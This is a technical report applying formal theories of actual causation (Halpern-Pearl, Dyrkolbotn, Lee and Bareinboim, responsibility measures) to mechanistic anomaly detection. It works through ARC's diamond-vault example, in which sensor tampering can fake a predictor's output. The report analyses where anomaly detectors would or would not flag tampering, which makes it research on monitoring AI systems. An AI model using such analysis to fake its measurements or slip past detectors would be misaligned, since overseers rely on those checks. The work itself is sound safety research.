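| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who could set both inputs but see only the camera would record the same results for the two systems. More trials wouldn't help, because the table already contains every combination of inputs. In the shortened models, under the modified definition, the two inputs together are a cause, but neither is a cause alone. The same input-output behaviour is therefore compatible with opposite answers about which route produced the picture, and only the intermediate steps distinguish them.

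Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, generalises this into the principle that "preemption requires proof". If an event would have been a but-for cause had some of the recognised causes been different, we should count it as a cause too, unless a variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. T = 0 shows that the standby device was blocked, and V = 0 shows the same for the live image. The shortened models contain no such evidence, so they give us no grounds for dismissing either input.

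With this principle, we also don't have to make the strange assumption that Billy's accurately thrown rock misses an intact bottle. Dyrkolbotn prefers to take the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle as direct evidence that it didn't contribute.

Dyrkolbotn thinks the modified definition breaks the principle. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, Julie's dose is a cause under the modified definition and Jane's is irrelevant, even though no variable represents anything blocking Jane's poison. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's dose is part of a joint cause. So the answer can depend on which values a variable could have taken, as well as which variables the model includes.

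### Answers that change as the model grows

The two full vault models are conservative extensions of the shortened one, in the sense defined in Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014). A conservative extension adds variables to a model, but whenever we set all the old variables except one, the remaining one takes the same value as it did in the original model. Adding T to the shortened model, "C is on if either input is on", makes the diamond the cause, while adding V makes the recording the cause.

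Halpern finds the same pattern in an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Two power sources, P and Q, can light a lamp L, and a switch S selects between them:

L = (¬S ∧ P) ∨ (S ∧ Q)

All three inputs are 1, so the current comes from Q. The updated Halpern-Pearl definition still counts P = 1 as a cause, because the lamp would depend on P if the switch were at 0. But the same equation fits a story in which Q is the switch. If Q is 1, the lamp lights when either P or S is 1, and if Q is 0, it lights only when P is 1 and S is 0. In that story, it seems reasonable to count P as a cause. When Halpern adds variables for the different ways the lamp can light, the updated definition counts P as a cause in the second story but not in the first.

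He concedes that a physical circuit may contain nothing that corresponds to these extra variables. He calls them "structuring" variables. They help a modeller organise the story, but adding one commits the modeller to the possibility of intervening on it. A neural network does have real intermediate values to intervene on, but someone has to find the ones that correspond to T and V.

Recoding a variable can matter as much as adding one. In an example from Ned Hall, one variable determines B and a second, D, determines E. Replacing the first variable with X, which is 1 if that variable and D agree, loses no information, but the equation for B must now include D, so D = 1 becomes a cause of B = 1. Hall called this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies with a poll in which the interviewers learn only what one voter prefers and whether a second voter agrees. The first voter's answer then does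 affect what they record for the second. His reply works because the poll computes its result from X and D, so the choice of coding should follow what the system computes.

Worse, the answer can keep changing. Suppose G = 1 and H = 1 are unrelated events, so at first G = 1 is not a cause of H = 1.

1. Add a variable X₁ whose actual value is 1, and let H be 0 if G and X₁ are both 0. The updated definition allows us to set X₁ to 0. H then depends on G, so G = 1 becomes a cause.
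2. Add Y₁, which copies X₁. Let H be 0 if G, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, and also if G is 1 while X₁ and Y₁ differ. If we now return just one of X₁ and Y₁ to its actual value, the two differ and H is 0 even with G at 1. The updated definition rules out such a witness, so G = 1 stops being a cause.
3. Add X₂, and G = 1 becomes a cause again. Add Y₂, and it stops.

Each step is a conservative extension, and the sequence can continue indefinitely. Halpern proves this for the updated definition. Under the modified definition, G = 1 never becomes a cause alone here, because we are not allowed to hold X₁ at 0. However, G = 1 and X₁ = 1 become a joint cause after the first step and stop being one after the second, so joint causes are still unstable.

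Halpern's partial remedy is to rank possible situations by how normal they are, and to accept a witness only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. If any situation in which a new variable departs from its equation is less normal than the actual one, then adding variables can't turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause. A joint event can still become a cause, but it can't stop being one and then become one again. Halpern admits that this assumption is strong, but thinks it is often reasonable because omitted variables usually have the values people would expect.

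That assumption is awkward for mechanistic anomaly detection because it treats the actual values of the new variables as normal, which is what a detector is supposed to check. The remedy also ensures only that non-causes remain non-causes in a more detailed model. Such a model can still overturn the reassuring conclusion that the diamond is a cause of the picture.

### Should a switch count as a cause?

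Holding variables at their actual values solves preemption, but it also makes causes of events that seem to make no difference. Lee and Bareinboim give the example of a switch S that sends current through one of two circuits, P and Q, either of which turns on a light Y:

- P = S
- Q = ¬S
- Y = P ∨ Q

With the switch S at 1, current flows through P and the light is on. With S at 0, current would flow through Q and the light would still be on. But if we hold Q at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0, the light goes out, so the modified definition counts S = 1 as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim think it shouldn't, since the switch only changes how an inevitable outcome comes about.

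Their alternative, productive actual causation, tests whether X = x caused Y = y by looking for another value x′ of X and a witness set W. The witness may take any values w′, including values it did not actually have. But W may contain only variables that would keep their actual values if we set X to x′. X = x is a cause if some choice of x′, W and w′ meets three conditions:

- Dependence: setting X to x′ and W to w′ changes the outcome, and no smaller selection from X and W could change it.
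- Production: there is a path from X to Y, outside W, on which every intermediate variable changes value and is itself a cause of Y = y. A direct link from X to Y meets this condition automatically.
- Asymmetry: if we fix X at x′ and recompute the model, X = x′ does not meet the first two conditions for Y = y.

The switch fails the dependence condition. Setting S to 0 changes both circuits, so neither may go into the witness, and without a witness the light stays on.

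Suzy's throw meets all three conditions. It meets the dependence condition because Billy's throw doesn't depend on hers and so may go into the witness. The bottle shatters if only one of them throws, but survives if neither does. Her throw meets the production condition because it works through her rock hitting the bottle, which changes along with the throw and is itself a cause. Finally, if she hadn't thrown, her not throwing would have failed the dependence condition, since switching to a throw would shatter the bottle whatever Billy did. Billy's throw fails the production condition because his only path to the bottle runs through his rock hitting it, and that variable is 0 whether or not he throws.

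Lee and Bareinboim compare their definition with several others. Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed one in 2018 that requires a chain of NESS causes from X = x to the outcome and no such chain from some alternative value of X. In 2021 Beckers relaxed the second requirement so that it applies only to the path that the actual cause took, and in 2025 he extended his approach to models that include chance. The comparison comes out as follows:

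| Definition | Is the switch a cause? | Is Suzy's throw a cause? | If two fires could each burn down a house, is each a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that Lee and Bareinboim want | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern-Pearl, all three versions | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only jointly in the modified version |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | No | No | Yes |
| Beckers, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
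| Lee and Bareinboim | No | Yes | Yes |

The table is based on the assumption that a switch should not count as a cause, but not everyone agrees. Lee and Bareinboim give another example, a multiplexer, which is a component that passes on one of two inputs. It has the same equation and values as Spohn's lamp, with different letters. Lee and Bareinboim use the asymmetry condition to exclude the selecting variable, since either setting would have produced the output in the same way. Halpern, however, lists the switch among the causes of the lamp being on, "as we would hope".

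For anomaly detection, I-don't-care-which-circuit intuitions are a poor guide.

Someone who only wants light has no reason to care which circuit carries the current. But a predictor may contain something that selects whether its picture comes from the diamond or a recording. The picture looks the same either way, so a detector needs to find that selection.

### Preemption or switching?

Lee and Bareinboim argue that no definition can distinguish preemption from switching unless the model represents the difference. Suppose we describe preemption with the single equation Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X), where X is the cause that wins and B is the backup. If B is 1, this reduces to Y = X ∨ ¬X. The switch reduces to the same equation when we leave out its circuits, so any definition that excludes the switch as a cause must also exclude X.

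The reduction works only if B is fixed at 1. If B can vary, the equation is equivalent to Y = X ∨ B. This is the form of the two-fires example, where Lee and Bareinboim count both inputs as causes. Treating the backup as part of the background is therefore a substantial choice. For example, if we fix D at 1 in the recorded-feed model, V = D ∧ ¬F becomes V = ¬F, and the model has the same equations as one of Lee and Bareinboim's switches.

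Their treatment of early preemption depends on a similar choice. Billy is ready to throw, but holds back because Suzy throws. They let a factor outside the model determine his readiness, so it can't go into the witness, and every variable inside the model changes if Suzy doesn't throw. Her throw then fails the dependence condition, just as the switch did. Most people would still say she broke the bottle. One of their repairs comes from the law, where a voluntary act by someone else can break a causal chain. If we treat Billy's decision as an independent act and hold it fixed, Suzy's throw counts as a cause again.

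The other repair is to describe the outcome in more detail. They illustrate this with a file server. Alice sends a file, then Bob does, and the outcome records whose file the server keeps. If the server keeps the first file, only Alice's request is a cause. If it keeps the last, only Bob's is, and if it merges the files, both are. But if we record only that some file appeared, all three policies look the same, and both requests count as causes. We can't describe the vault's outcome in more detail, because the fake picture matches the real one by construction, so we have to rely on the intermediate variables.

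A more general argument suggests that some instability is unavoidable. Clarke, in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, describes two cases:

- Jo eats a mint that contains a stimulant and its antidote. The stimulant would keep her awake if the antidote were absent. She falls asleep.
- Anna eats an amber pill and a black pill. The amber pill releases a sedative and stops the black pill from releasing another. She falls asleep.

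In an informal survey, people denied that the mint caused Jo to sleep and agreed that the amber pill caused Anna to sleep. Clarke then describes a third case that contains every detail of the first two, in which Jo and Anna are the same woman, the mint is the amber pill, and the antidote is its sedative. The stimulant "keeps her awake" only by stopping the black pill's sedative. A theory that matches people's answers in both shorter cases must reverse one of those answers when applied to the full description.

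We can tell the story of the standby device in the same two ways. In the first, the diamond threatens the picture by keeping the device off, then rescues it by appearing in it. In the second, the diamond supplies the picture before the device has to. Clarke assumes that extra detail should never reverse a definite answer, and concludes that no coherent theory can respect both intuitions. Lee and Bareinboim disagree and say that intermediate variables should be able to change the answer. They prove that their definition avoids Halpern's endless alternation, but it remains open whether its answers always stay the same under conservative extensions. A detector can tolerate some dependence on the choice of variables if it uses the same variables for the trusted set and for new inputs, because it then compares answers within one model.

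### When nothing blocks the losing route

In the cases so far, something stopped the losing route before it reached the outcome. In trumping preemption, both routes run to the end and one takes priority. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer 2021) discusses the usual example, in which a major and a sergeant simultaneously order a corporal to advance, and the corporal advances. Because soldiers obey the higher rank, Lewis and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer held that only the major's order was a cause. Others think both orders were causes, since the corporal heard both and would have obeyed either one alone.

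M and S stand for the major's and the sergeant's orders, with 1 for "advance", −1 for "retreat" and 0 for no order. The corporal obeys the major if M is 1 or −1, and the sergeant if M is 0. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition counts both orders as causes in this model. If we add a variable for whether the sergeant's order takes effect, the definition counts only the major's order. Fischer objects that the extra variable misdescribes a case in which both processes run to completion, and that we have no basis for deciding which model to prefer.

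Under the modified definition, the major's order is the cause, even without the extra variable. Had the major ordered a retreat, the corporal would have retreated, whereas changing the sergeant's order makes no difference while M is 1. But this result depends on including retreat as a possible order. If each officer can only order an advance or stay silent, the rule becomes "advance if either gives the order", and only the two orders together count as a cause.

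Something similar could happen in the vault. Suppose a monitor receives both a live image and a recording, each showing a diamond, and displays the recording whenever there is one. Nothing cuts off the live signal, so there is no V to hold at 0. If we stop the recording, the monitor displays the live image and the diamond stays on the screen. But if we replace the recording with footage of an empty pedestal, the diamond disappears, while replacing the live image with that footage has no effect. Changing what a signal shows can reveal that the monitor gives it priority, even when turning the signal off would not.

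### Several concepts of causation

Fischer thinks that cases like trumping are hard because people expect one concept of actual causation to cover them all. He distinguishes three:

- A total cause passes the but-for test.
- A path-changing cause makes a difference once we hold some other variables at their actual values.
- A contributing cause makes a difference once we set some other variables to suitable values, which need not be their actual ones. This is close to the updated Halpern-Pearl definition.

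Every total cause is also a path-changing cause, and every path-changing cause is a contributing cause. In the trumping case, both orders are contributing causes, but only the major's is a total cause. This explains why people want to count both orders as causes and still feel that they differ.

The distinction also eases the dispute about switches. In one of Fischer's examples, a bulb lights if two people set their switches to the same position. The first person chooses a position and the second copies it. The second person's choice is a total cause of the light, while the first person's is only a path-changing cause, because it determines which wire carries the current but not whether the bulb lights.

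Fischer's main defence of the three concepts is that we can use them to work out what it would take to prevent an outcome. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots someone while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't. The trainee's shot is a path-changing cause, and the case has the same form as the standby device. To save the victim, we would have to stop the trainee and then deal with a second threat that our first intervention had set off. If both assassins shot at once, we would have to stop two threats already under way. Fischer adds that backups can be hard to discover, because they may do nothing until someone removes the first cause.

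Hall's account, which separates dependence from production, is also pluralist, but Fischer argues that it handles omissions badly. Suppose two lifeguards, a chief and an assistant, can save a drowning child only by going out together. The assistant always does what the chief does, so when the chief stays ashore, both stay and the child drowns. The drowning doesn't depend on the assistant's choice, and an omission doesn't produce anything in Hall's sense, so on his account the assistant isn't a cause of either kind. Fischer finds this implausible and counts the assistant as a contributing cause.

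In the vault, the kind of cause can change while the route stays the same. With no device attached, the safe diamond is a total cause of the picture. With the standby device armed, the safe diamond is only a path-changing cause, though the picture still comes from it. A detector that required the same kind of cause as in the trusted set would flag the device before it had done anything, while a detector that checked only which route produced the picture would not. Which detector is better depends on whether the aim is to check this picture or to find equipment that could fake a later one.

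## What if the normal and the anomalous route are both complete?

With the standby device and the recorded feed, one route stops the other, and an intermediate variable records which one was stopped. Suppose instead that the robber comes to the five-lever vault when all five levers are on. The wall stops the robber, so D is 1 and the diamond sets off both sensors. Levers 4 and 5 also set off both sensors, independently of the diamond, and neither route stops the other.

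Xu's search for the cheapest plan would never select this one, because it costs five dollars and a two-dollar plan would work. A search that ignored price or allowed for the wall failing might select it. The same structure can arise without tampering. In ARC's example, a language model outputs the claim that at least one of two propositions is true, and it may well represent both as true.

| What we change | D | L4 | L5 | C | S | Y |
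|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn off levers 4 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the diamond and turn off lever 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove the diamond and turn off lever 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output doesn't depend on either route alone. With the standby device, we recovered the dependence on the diamond by holding T at its actual value of 0. That doesn't work here, because both sensors read 1, and holding either of them at 1 keeps the output the same whatever the other reads.

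### Why the joint causes mix the two routes

Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, D = 1 and L4 = 1 are a joint cause of Y = 1. Setting both to 0 stops the camera's signal, and neither change is enough by itself, so the pair is minimal. D = 1 and L5 = 1 are a joint cause for the same reason, with the scale in place of the camera. Levers 4 and 5 are not a joint cause, because the diamond still sets off both sensors without them. All three variables together are not a joint cause either, because a smaller set is enough. D in either pair can be replaced with the wall or any one of the three levers that build it, which makes ten joint causes in all. Each sensor's reading is a cause alone, but this doesn't show which route was at work, because both routes pass through the sensors.

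Each of the ten pairs must have one member from the diamond's side and one from the tampering. To make the output fail, we have to break every complete route somewhere, and changes confined to one route leave the other intact. So whenever two separate routes each suffice and neither disturbs the other, no joint cause under the modified definition can lie entirely on the normal route. We therefore can't use this definition to attribute the output to the diamond alone or to the tampering alone.

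Under the original definition, by contrast, D = 1, L4 = 1 and L5 = 1 are each causes. We may hold lever 4 off, even though it was on, and then the output depends on D. We may also suppose the diamond is gone, and then the output depends on lever 4 and on lever 5. The second half of AC2 is satisfied too, because returning other variables to their actual values of 1 can't make the output fail. The updated definition gives the same three causes. The NESS test does too, since D = 1 guarantees that both sensors report a diamond, while each lever guarantees it for one sensor.

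Two newer accounts also favour single causes. Lee and Bareinboim count D and lever 4 each as a cause of the camera's reading, as they do with the two fires, and leave joint causes for later work. Andreas and Guenther (2022) start from a model that contains no information about whether the effect occurs, and ask whether the effect will occur if the candidate cause does. Knowing only that lever 5 is on isn't enough to determine the output, but adding either that lever 4 is on or that the diamond is safe is enough.

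### Do overdetermining causes act singly or only together?

Philosophers have debated the same choice using the example of two rocks that hit a window at the same moment. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, calls the view that each throw caused the window to shatter individualism, and the view that only the two throws together did collectivism. He notes that the plain but-for test leads to collectivism, while a simple test of whether an event was sufficient, given the laws of nature, leads to individualism. Lewis and Mackie both found the intuitions unclear and favored collectivism for theoretical reasons. Schaffer favors individualism and gives four arguments for that view.

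The first concerns what we use causes for, which is to predict, explain and control their effects and to hold people responsible for them. Each throw can be used for all of these purposes. Someone who knows that one rock is flying hard and straight at the window can predict that it will shatter, and a judge would still hold the vandal who threw it responsible even if the other rock would have broken the window anyway.

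The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected that prediction and explanation require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, and neither rock does this if the other has already made the shattering certain. Schaffer answers with a case of preemption, in which a bold vandal with a weak arm throws first and so stops a timid vandal with a strong arm from throwing. The weak throw broke the window even though it lowered the chance that the window would break.

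The second argument is that a complete process runs from each rock to the window. In most leading theories, the cause in a preemption case is now the one whose process ran to completion, and here both processes did. A collectivist could reply that an effect should also depend on its cause. Schaffer thinks this requirement is unreliable wherever there is a backup, as we already know from preemption cases.

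Third, he asks the collectivist what each rock did separately. If each did nothing, it is a mystery how they broke the window together. If each contributed part of the force, that part was enough to break the window, so it is hard to see why each throw isn't a cause.

Finally, Schaffer points out that our intuitions follow the wording. We think of nine causes when we hear about nine riflemen, but only one when we hear about one firing squad. He can explain the second reaction by what the conversation is about, but he sees no comparable way for a collectivist to explain the first.

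Not all of this carries over to the vault. We can predict Y from knowing that D is 1, but knowing only that lever 4 is on tells us just what the camera will report. Schaffer requires each redundant event to be able to cause the effect without the others, so strictly his overdetermining causes of Y are the safe diamond and the two levers together. A collectivist who followed him would name all three variables as the cause, which is more than the modified definition allows. The point about control is also weaker here, because lever 4 can only be on or off and turning it off changes nothing, whereas throwing a rock harder breaks the window sooner.

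The arguments about complete processes and separate contributions carry over, at least for each sensor. An answer that the two routes can't be told apart is of little use to a detector.

The two sides still agree about everything in the table of interventions, but they disagree about which rows make an event count as a cause. That disagreement matters only when a definition of the normal reason uses the word "cause".

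### Overdetermined or preempted?

Dyrkolbotn offers a vocabulary that works with any theory of causation. Suppose a theory has told us which variables are causes of an outcome.

- An overdetermining cause is one that the theory recognises but that fails the but-for test.
- A putative cause is a variable that would pass the but-for test if we changed some of the recognised causes and held some of the other variables at their actual values.
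- A preempted cause is a putative cause that the theory does not recognise as a cause.

What counts as a cause depends on the limits on what we may change. Dyrkolbotn's example is the American election that Donald Trump won without New York. A vote for Trump in Pennsylvania is a putative cause of his victory, because we can imagine fewer of his other supporters turning out until that vote becomes decisive. To make a New York vote for him decisive, we would have to turn other candidates' voters into Trump voters, and the votes for other candidates were not causes of his victory.

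Dyrkolbotn counts every member of a joint cause as a cause, so with all five levers on, D, L4 and L5 are overdetermining causes and none is preempted. In the recorded-feed case, D is preempted, as V = 0 proves. These labels depend on the theory of causation we start from. If we start from the but-for test, there can be no overdetermining causes.

This vocabulary exposes a gap in the modified definition that matters for tampering. Suppose lever 5 is off and the other four are on. The camera now has two sufficient sources, the diamond and lever 4, but the scale has only the diamond. Removing the diamond is enough to make the output fail, so D = 1 is a cause by itself. D and lever 4 therefore can't form a joint cause, and lever 4 isn't part of any cause. Yet if we remove the diamond and hold the scale reading fixed, the output depends on lever 4. Lever 4 is therefore a putative cause, and no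 variable shows that anything blocked its signal. By Dyrkolbotn's principle that preemption requires proof, it should count as a cause. The modified definition leaves the camera tampering out of the causes of the output because the scale reading still depends only on the diamond.

Dyrkolbotn's poisoning cases suggest a similar worry about signals that add up. Jane gives half a lethal dose. Under the modified definition, her dose is irrelevant if Julie gives a full lethal dose and could have given none. If Julie is replaced by Mary and Mia, who each give 99 per cent of a lethal dose, Jane's dose becomes part of a cause, even though it is now a smaller share of the poison.

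We can build a sensor that behaves in the same way. It fires when its signals add up to at least 1, and it receives 1 from the diamond and ½ from a tampering device. Only the diamond's signal is a cause. If we instead send the diamond's signal through two wires that carry ½ each, cutting any one of the three signals leaves a total of 1, but cutting any two makes the sensor fail. The device is now part of a joint cause, even though the diamond contributes as much as before. In a neural network, where many contributions add up and several components may do the same job, what counts as a cause could therefore depend on how the modeller divides the signal from the normal route.

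### How much responsibility does each route have?

Instead of a yes or no, we could ask for a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for this purpose. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a cause, then the cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

A but-for cause is decisive without any other changes, so its degree of responsibility is 1. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner has degree 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before one vote is decisive, so each has degree 1/6. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, by Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, starts from the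 same difficulty, that people must often judge joint outcomes that no single contributor could have changed.

With all five levers on, turning off either lever 4 or lever 5 is enough to make the output depend on D. Removing the diamond is enough to make it depend on lever 4, and also on lever 5. Each of the three therefore needs one change, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. With only the wall in place, D has degree 1, and with only the tampering, levers 4 and 5 each have degree 1. A fall from 1 to 1/2 therefore shows that a second route exists, but we can't use the degree to tell the routes apart because it is the same for both.

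*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that this measure discards information. In its running example, players 1 and 3 are responsible together, as are players 2 and 3. The measure gives each player 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. D is in player 3's position in our case. The paper prefers a measure based on the Shapley value, which divides credit by considering every order in which the members of a group could join.

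If we remove D, lever 4 and lever 5 one after another, there are six possible orders. Removing D makes the output fail in four of them, and removing each lever does so in one. That gives D a share of 2/3 and each lever 1/6. These shares are a poor measure of how normal the output was, because more thorough tampering makes the diamond look more responsible. With n sensors, each with its own tampering lever, D's share is n/(n + 1). Tampering with ten sensors instead of two would raise it to 10/11, since each extra sensor adds another place to break the anomalous route.

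*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) instead averages over all the states the other variables could be in and counts groups of variables as causes. It considers only direct causes, so to use its averaging we have to leave out the sensors and write the output as Y = D ∨ (L4 ∧ L5). The output is then 1 in five of the eight possible states. Setting D or both levers to 1 raises this proportion to 1, while setting only lever 4 to 1 raises it to 3/4. These figures are just a first step in the paper's method, but they describe the case well, because the diamond is a complete route by itself and the two levers form one only together.

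We can calculate all these numbers only if we know what happened. For cases where we don't, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility. If one marksman in a squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose an inspector knows that levers 4 and 5 are on and thinks the wall is equally likely to be up or down. Lever 4's responsibility is 1/2 if the wall is up and 1 if it is down, so its degree of blame is 3/4. The degree of blame for D = 1 is 1/4.

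### Four definitions of "for the normal reason"

A researcher at ARC wrote in a recent overview of its work that nobody had yet turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. With theories of actual causation, we can at least write down some candidates. The four definitions below and the table of their results are original to this report.

Some conventions come first. The sensors and the output lie on both routes and are causes in every case, so they can't count for either side. Whatever made the diamond safe doesn't count either, because on Xu's view the diamond may be safe for any reason. That leaves D on the normal route (together with V in the recorded-feed case), and the tampering variables on the anomalous one. The causes are those of the modified definition, with each member of a joint cause counted separately, as Dyrkolbotn does.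 An output of "diamond" then happens for the normal reason if:

1. Some actual cause of it lies on the normal route.
2. Every actual cause of it lies on the normal route.
3. The normal route would suffice with the anomalous one switched off. In the five-lever vault, this means (M, u) ⊨ [L4 ← 0, L5 ← 0] Y = 1.
4. The output would fail without the normal route, which means (M, u) ⊨ [D ← 0] Y = 0.

| Case | Diamond | Tampering | 1. Some cause normal | 2. Every cause normal | 3. Normal route suffices | 4. Output needs normal route |
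|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall only | Safe | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering only | Gone | Active | No | No | No | No |
| Standby device | Safe | Idle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recorded feed | Safe | Active | No | No | Yes | No |
| Both complete | Safe | Active | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All four definitions accept the wall and reject plain tampering, so those two cases can't help us choose. Definition 4 rejects the standby device because removing the diamond would switch it on. Definition 3 accepts the recorded feed because the live image would get through if the recording stopped, even though the picture on the screen came from the recording.

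When both routes are complete, the output happens for the normal reason under Definitions 1 and 3 but not under Definitions 2 and 4. The verdict under Definition 1 depends on counting the members of a joint cause separately, so the argument about rocks and windows affects the verdict about the diamond here. A strict collectivist, who required the whole joint cause to lie on the normal route, would reach the opposite verdict, because every joint cause includes a tampering lever.

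ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a simple check that gives the same five answers as Definition 1. The paper uses a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules, in which a "glider" is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally. One sensor often fires 100 steps after another does, and the explanation is that a glider appears and nothing gets in its way. To test whether this explains a particular pair of firings, ARC checks whether both things happened.

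In the vault example, an output passes the check if the diamond was safe and its signal reached the sensors. The cases with the wall and the standby device pass, but the recorded feed fails because the live image never got through. With all five levers on, the output passes because every step of the normal explanation happened, and the extra levers don't affect the result. ARC proposed the check only for explanations as simple as this one, and expected the general problem to be harder.

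### Which definition suits which purpose?

If we only want to know whether the diamond is safe, Definition 3 gives the right answer in all five cases, including the recorded feed. The other definitions never classify a stolen diamond as safe, but they do raise false alarms about safe ones. Definition 1 raises one, Definition 2 raises two and Definition 4 raises three.

However, Definition 3 can accept one if the tampering affects the diamond as well as the camera. For example, a thief might steal the diamond only when the recording is playing, so that D = ¬F. The recording plays, the diamond is gone and the screen still shows it. If we switch off the recording and recompute, the thief doesn't steal the diamond and the live image shows it, so Definition 3 is satisfied. We can repair the definition by holding D at its actual value while we switch off the recording. The screen then goes blank,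 as it should.

If we can find D in the model well enough to hold it fixed for this repair, we can read off whether it is 1, and we don't need a theory of causation to determine whether the diamond is safe. If we can't find D, we would need to know which variables make up the anomalous route to switch them off, and we can't identify them from a trusted set that contains no tampering. Definition 3 matches this purpose best but is probably the least practical of the four.

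Definition 2 is the natural choice for detecting tampering, because it rejects exactly the three cases in which tampering is active. Definition 4 also rejects the case with the idle standby device, which is useful for finding such equipment before it does anything. Both definitions have to be applied to one sensor at a time. With lever 4 on, lever 5 off and the wall up, both accept the combined output, because the scale's reading still depends on the diamond. They reject the camera's output when it is considered alone.

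Tampering is worth detecting even when it made no difference. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that detecting tampering may be easier than getting arbitrary knowledge out of a model, partly because failed attempts may leave evidence, though it calls this view quite speculative. A plan that builds the wall and also turns on levers 4 and 5 is such evidence. The diamond is safe, but the system that produced the plan will fake the sensors, and Definitions 1 and 3 would not flag the plan. The plan also doesn't fit the benchmark's split between real positives, which involve no tampering, and fake positives, which do, because the sensors were faked but what they reported was true.

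ARC's remarks support both answers. Xu thought that the two extra levers would not really matter, which fits Definitions 1 and 3. But when ARC describes how to use a detector for planning, it would reject any plan under which the diamond might look safe for an abnormal reason, which is closer to Definition 2. Being willing to reject a good wall is sensible when choosing plans, since the same wall without levers 4 and 5 is cheaper and passes every test.

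The remaining purpose is to judge what the model relied on, which can mean several things. Schaffer discusses Louis Loeb's example of someone who works out that the dog must be outside just as he sees it through the window. Loeb thinks he did infer that the dog was outside, although he would have believed it anyway. By the same reasoning, a predictor that represents a safe diamond and two faked sensors did use the diamond to make its forecast, and Definition 1 correctly counts it as doing so. Definition 2 tests whether the predictor used anything else.

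People often ask what a model relied on because they want to know how it will behave on other inputs, and Definition 4 is the relevant one for that purpose. With all five levers on, the forecast is correct, but if the wall fails tomorrow and levers 4 and 5 stay on, the predictor will forecast the same readings.

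## Where does the standard of what is normal come from?

All four candidate definitions of "for the normal reason" assume that the diamond's route is normal and the levers' route is not, but nothing in the equations determines this. Several theories of actual causation include a notion of normality that we could try to borrow. However, philosophers introduced it to solve a different problem, and it tends to have the opposite effect from the one we want.

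### Same equations, different verdicts

Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a window at the same moment. Let X = 1 and Y = 1 stand for the two throws and Z = 1 for the shattering, so that Z = X ∨ Y. McDonald compares this with a case of "bogus prevention" in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*. An assassin plans to poison a king's coffee but changes her mind. The king's bodyguard, who compulsively adds an antidote every morning, has already added it, and the king survives. Now let X = 1 mean that the assassin adds no poison, Y = 1 that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and Z = 1 that the king survives. The equation is again Z = X ∨ Y, and all three variables are again 1.

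Billy's throw and the antidote occupy the same place in the same model, so a definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat them alike. Yet it seems natural to say that Billy's throw helped break the window, and wrong to say that the antidote saved the king.

A preemption case can also have the same equations as a case that people judge differently. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, describes two bodyguards who want credit for foiling a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the drink. The second waits for the antidote to go in and then adds the poison, and the victim lives. If we hold fixed that the poison is in the drink, the victim's survival depends on the antidote. With suitable coding, this case has the same equations as one in which an assassin poisons a drink while a backup stands by. Most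 people say the assassin caused the death but deny that the antidote caused the survival, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Ned Hall called cases like the bodyguards' "short circuits".

### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock respond with the ranking of possible worlds that Halpern also used to limit how far verdicts change as a model grows. A world here is an assignment of values to the endogenous variables, and it may break the equations. Some worlds are at least as normal as others, written ⪰, and some pairs can't be compared. To count as a cause of φ in context u, X = x must pass the updated Halpern-Pearl definition with a witness that meets one further condition:

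s(X ← x′, W ← w′) ⪰ s(u)

The witness world is on the left and the actual world is on the right. The witness world results when we change the candidate cause and hold the witness variables fixed.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the example of a commuter who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he arrives at 6:10. He would have been home on time if the traffic had been lighter or, we may suppose, if he had left at 5:20. Lighter traffic would have been more normal than what happened, while leaving at 5:20 would have been less normal, so the traffic counts as a cause of his lateness and his 5:30 departure does not. For the same reason, oxygen does not count as a cause of an ordinary fire, although it would in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen.

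The king's survival depends on the antidote only in a world where the assassin adds poison and the bodyguard forgets his routine. Both changes make the world less normal, so the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint isn't one either, because it has the same witness world. The king's survival therefore has no cause in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock reach the same result for their version of the story and don't find it especially counterintuitive.

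The ranking also makes causation a matter of degree. If two events qualify as causes, the one with the more normal witness world is the better cause.

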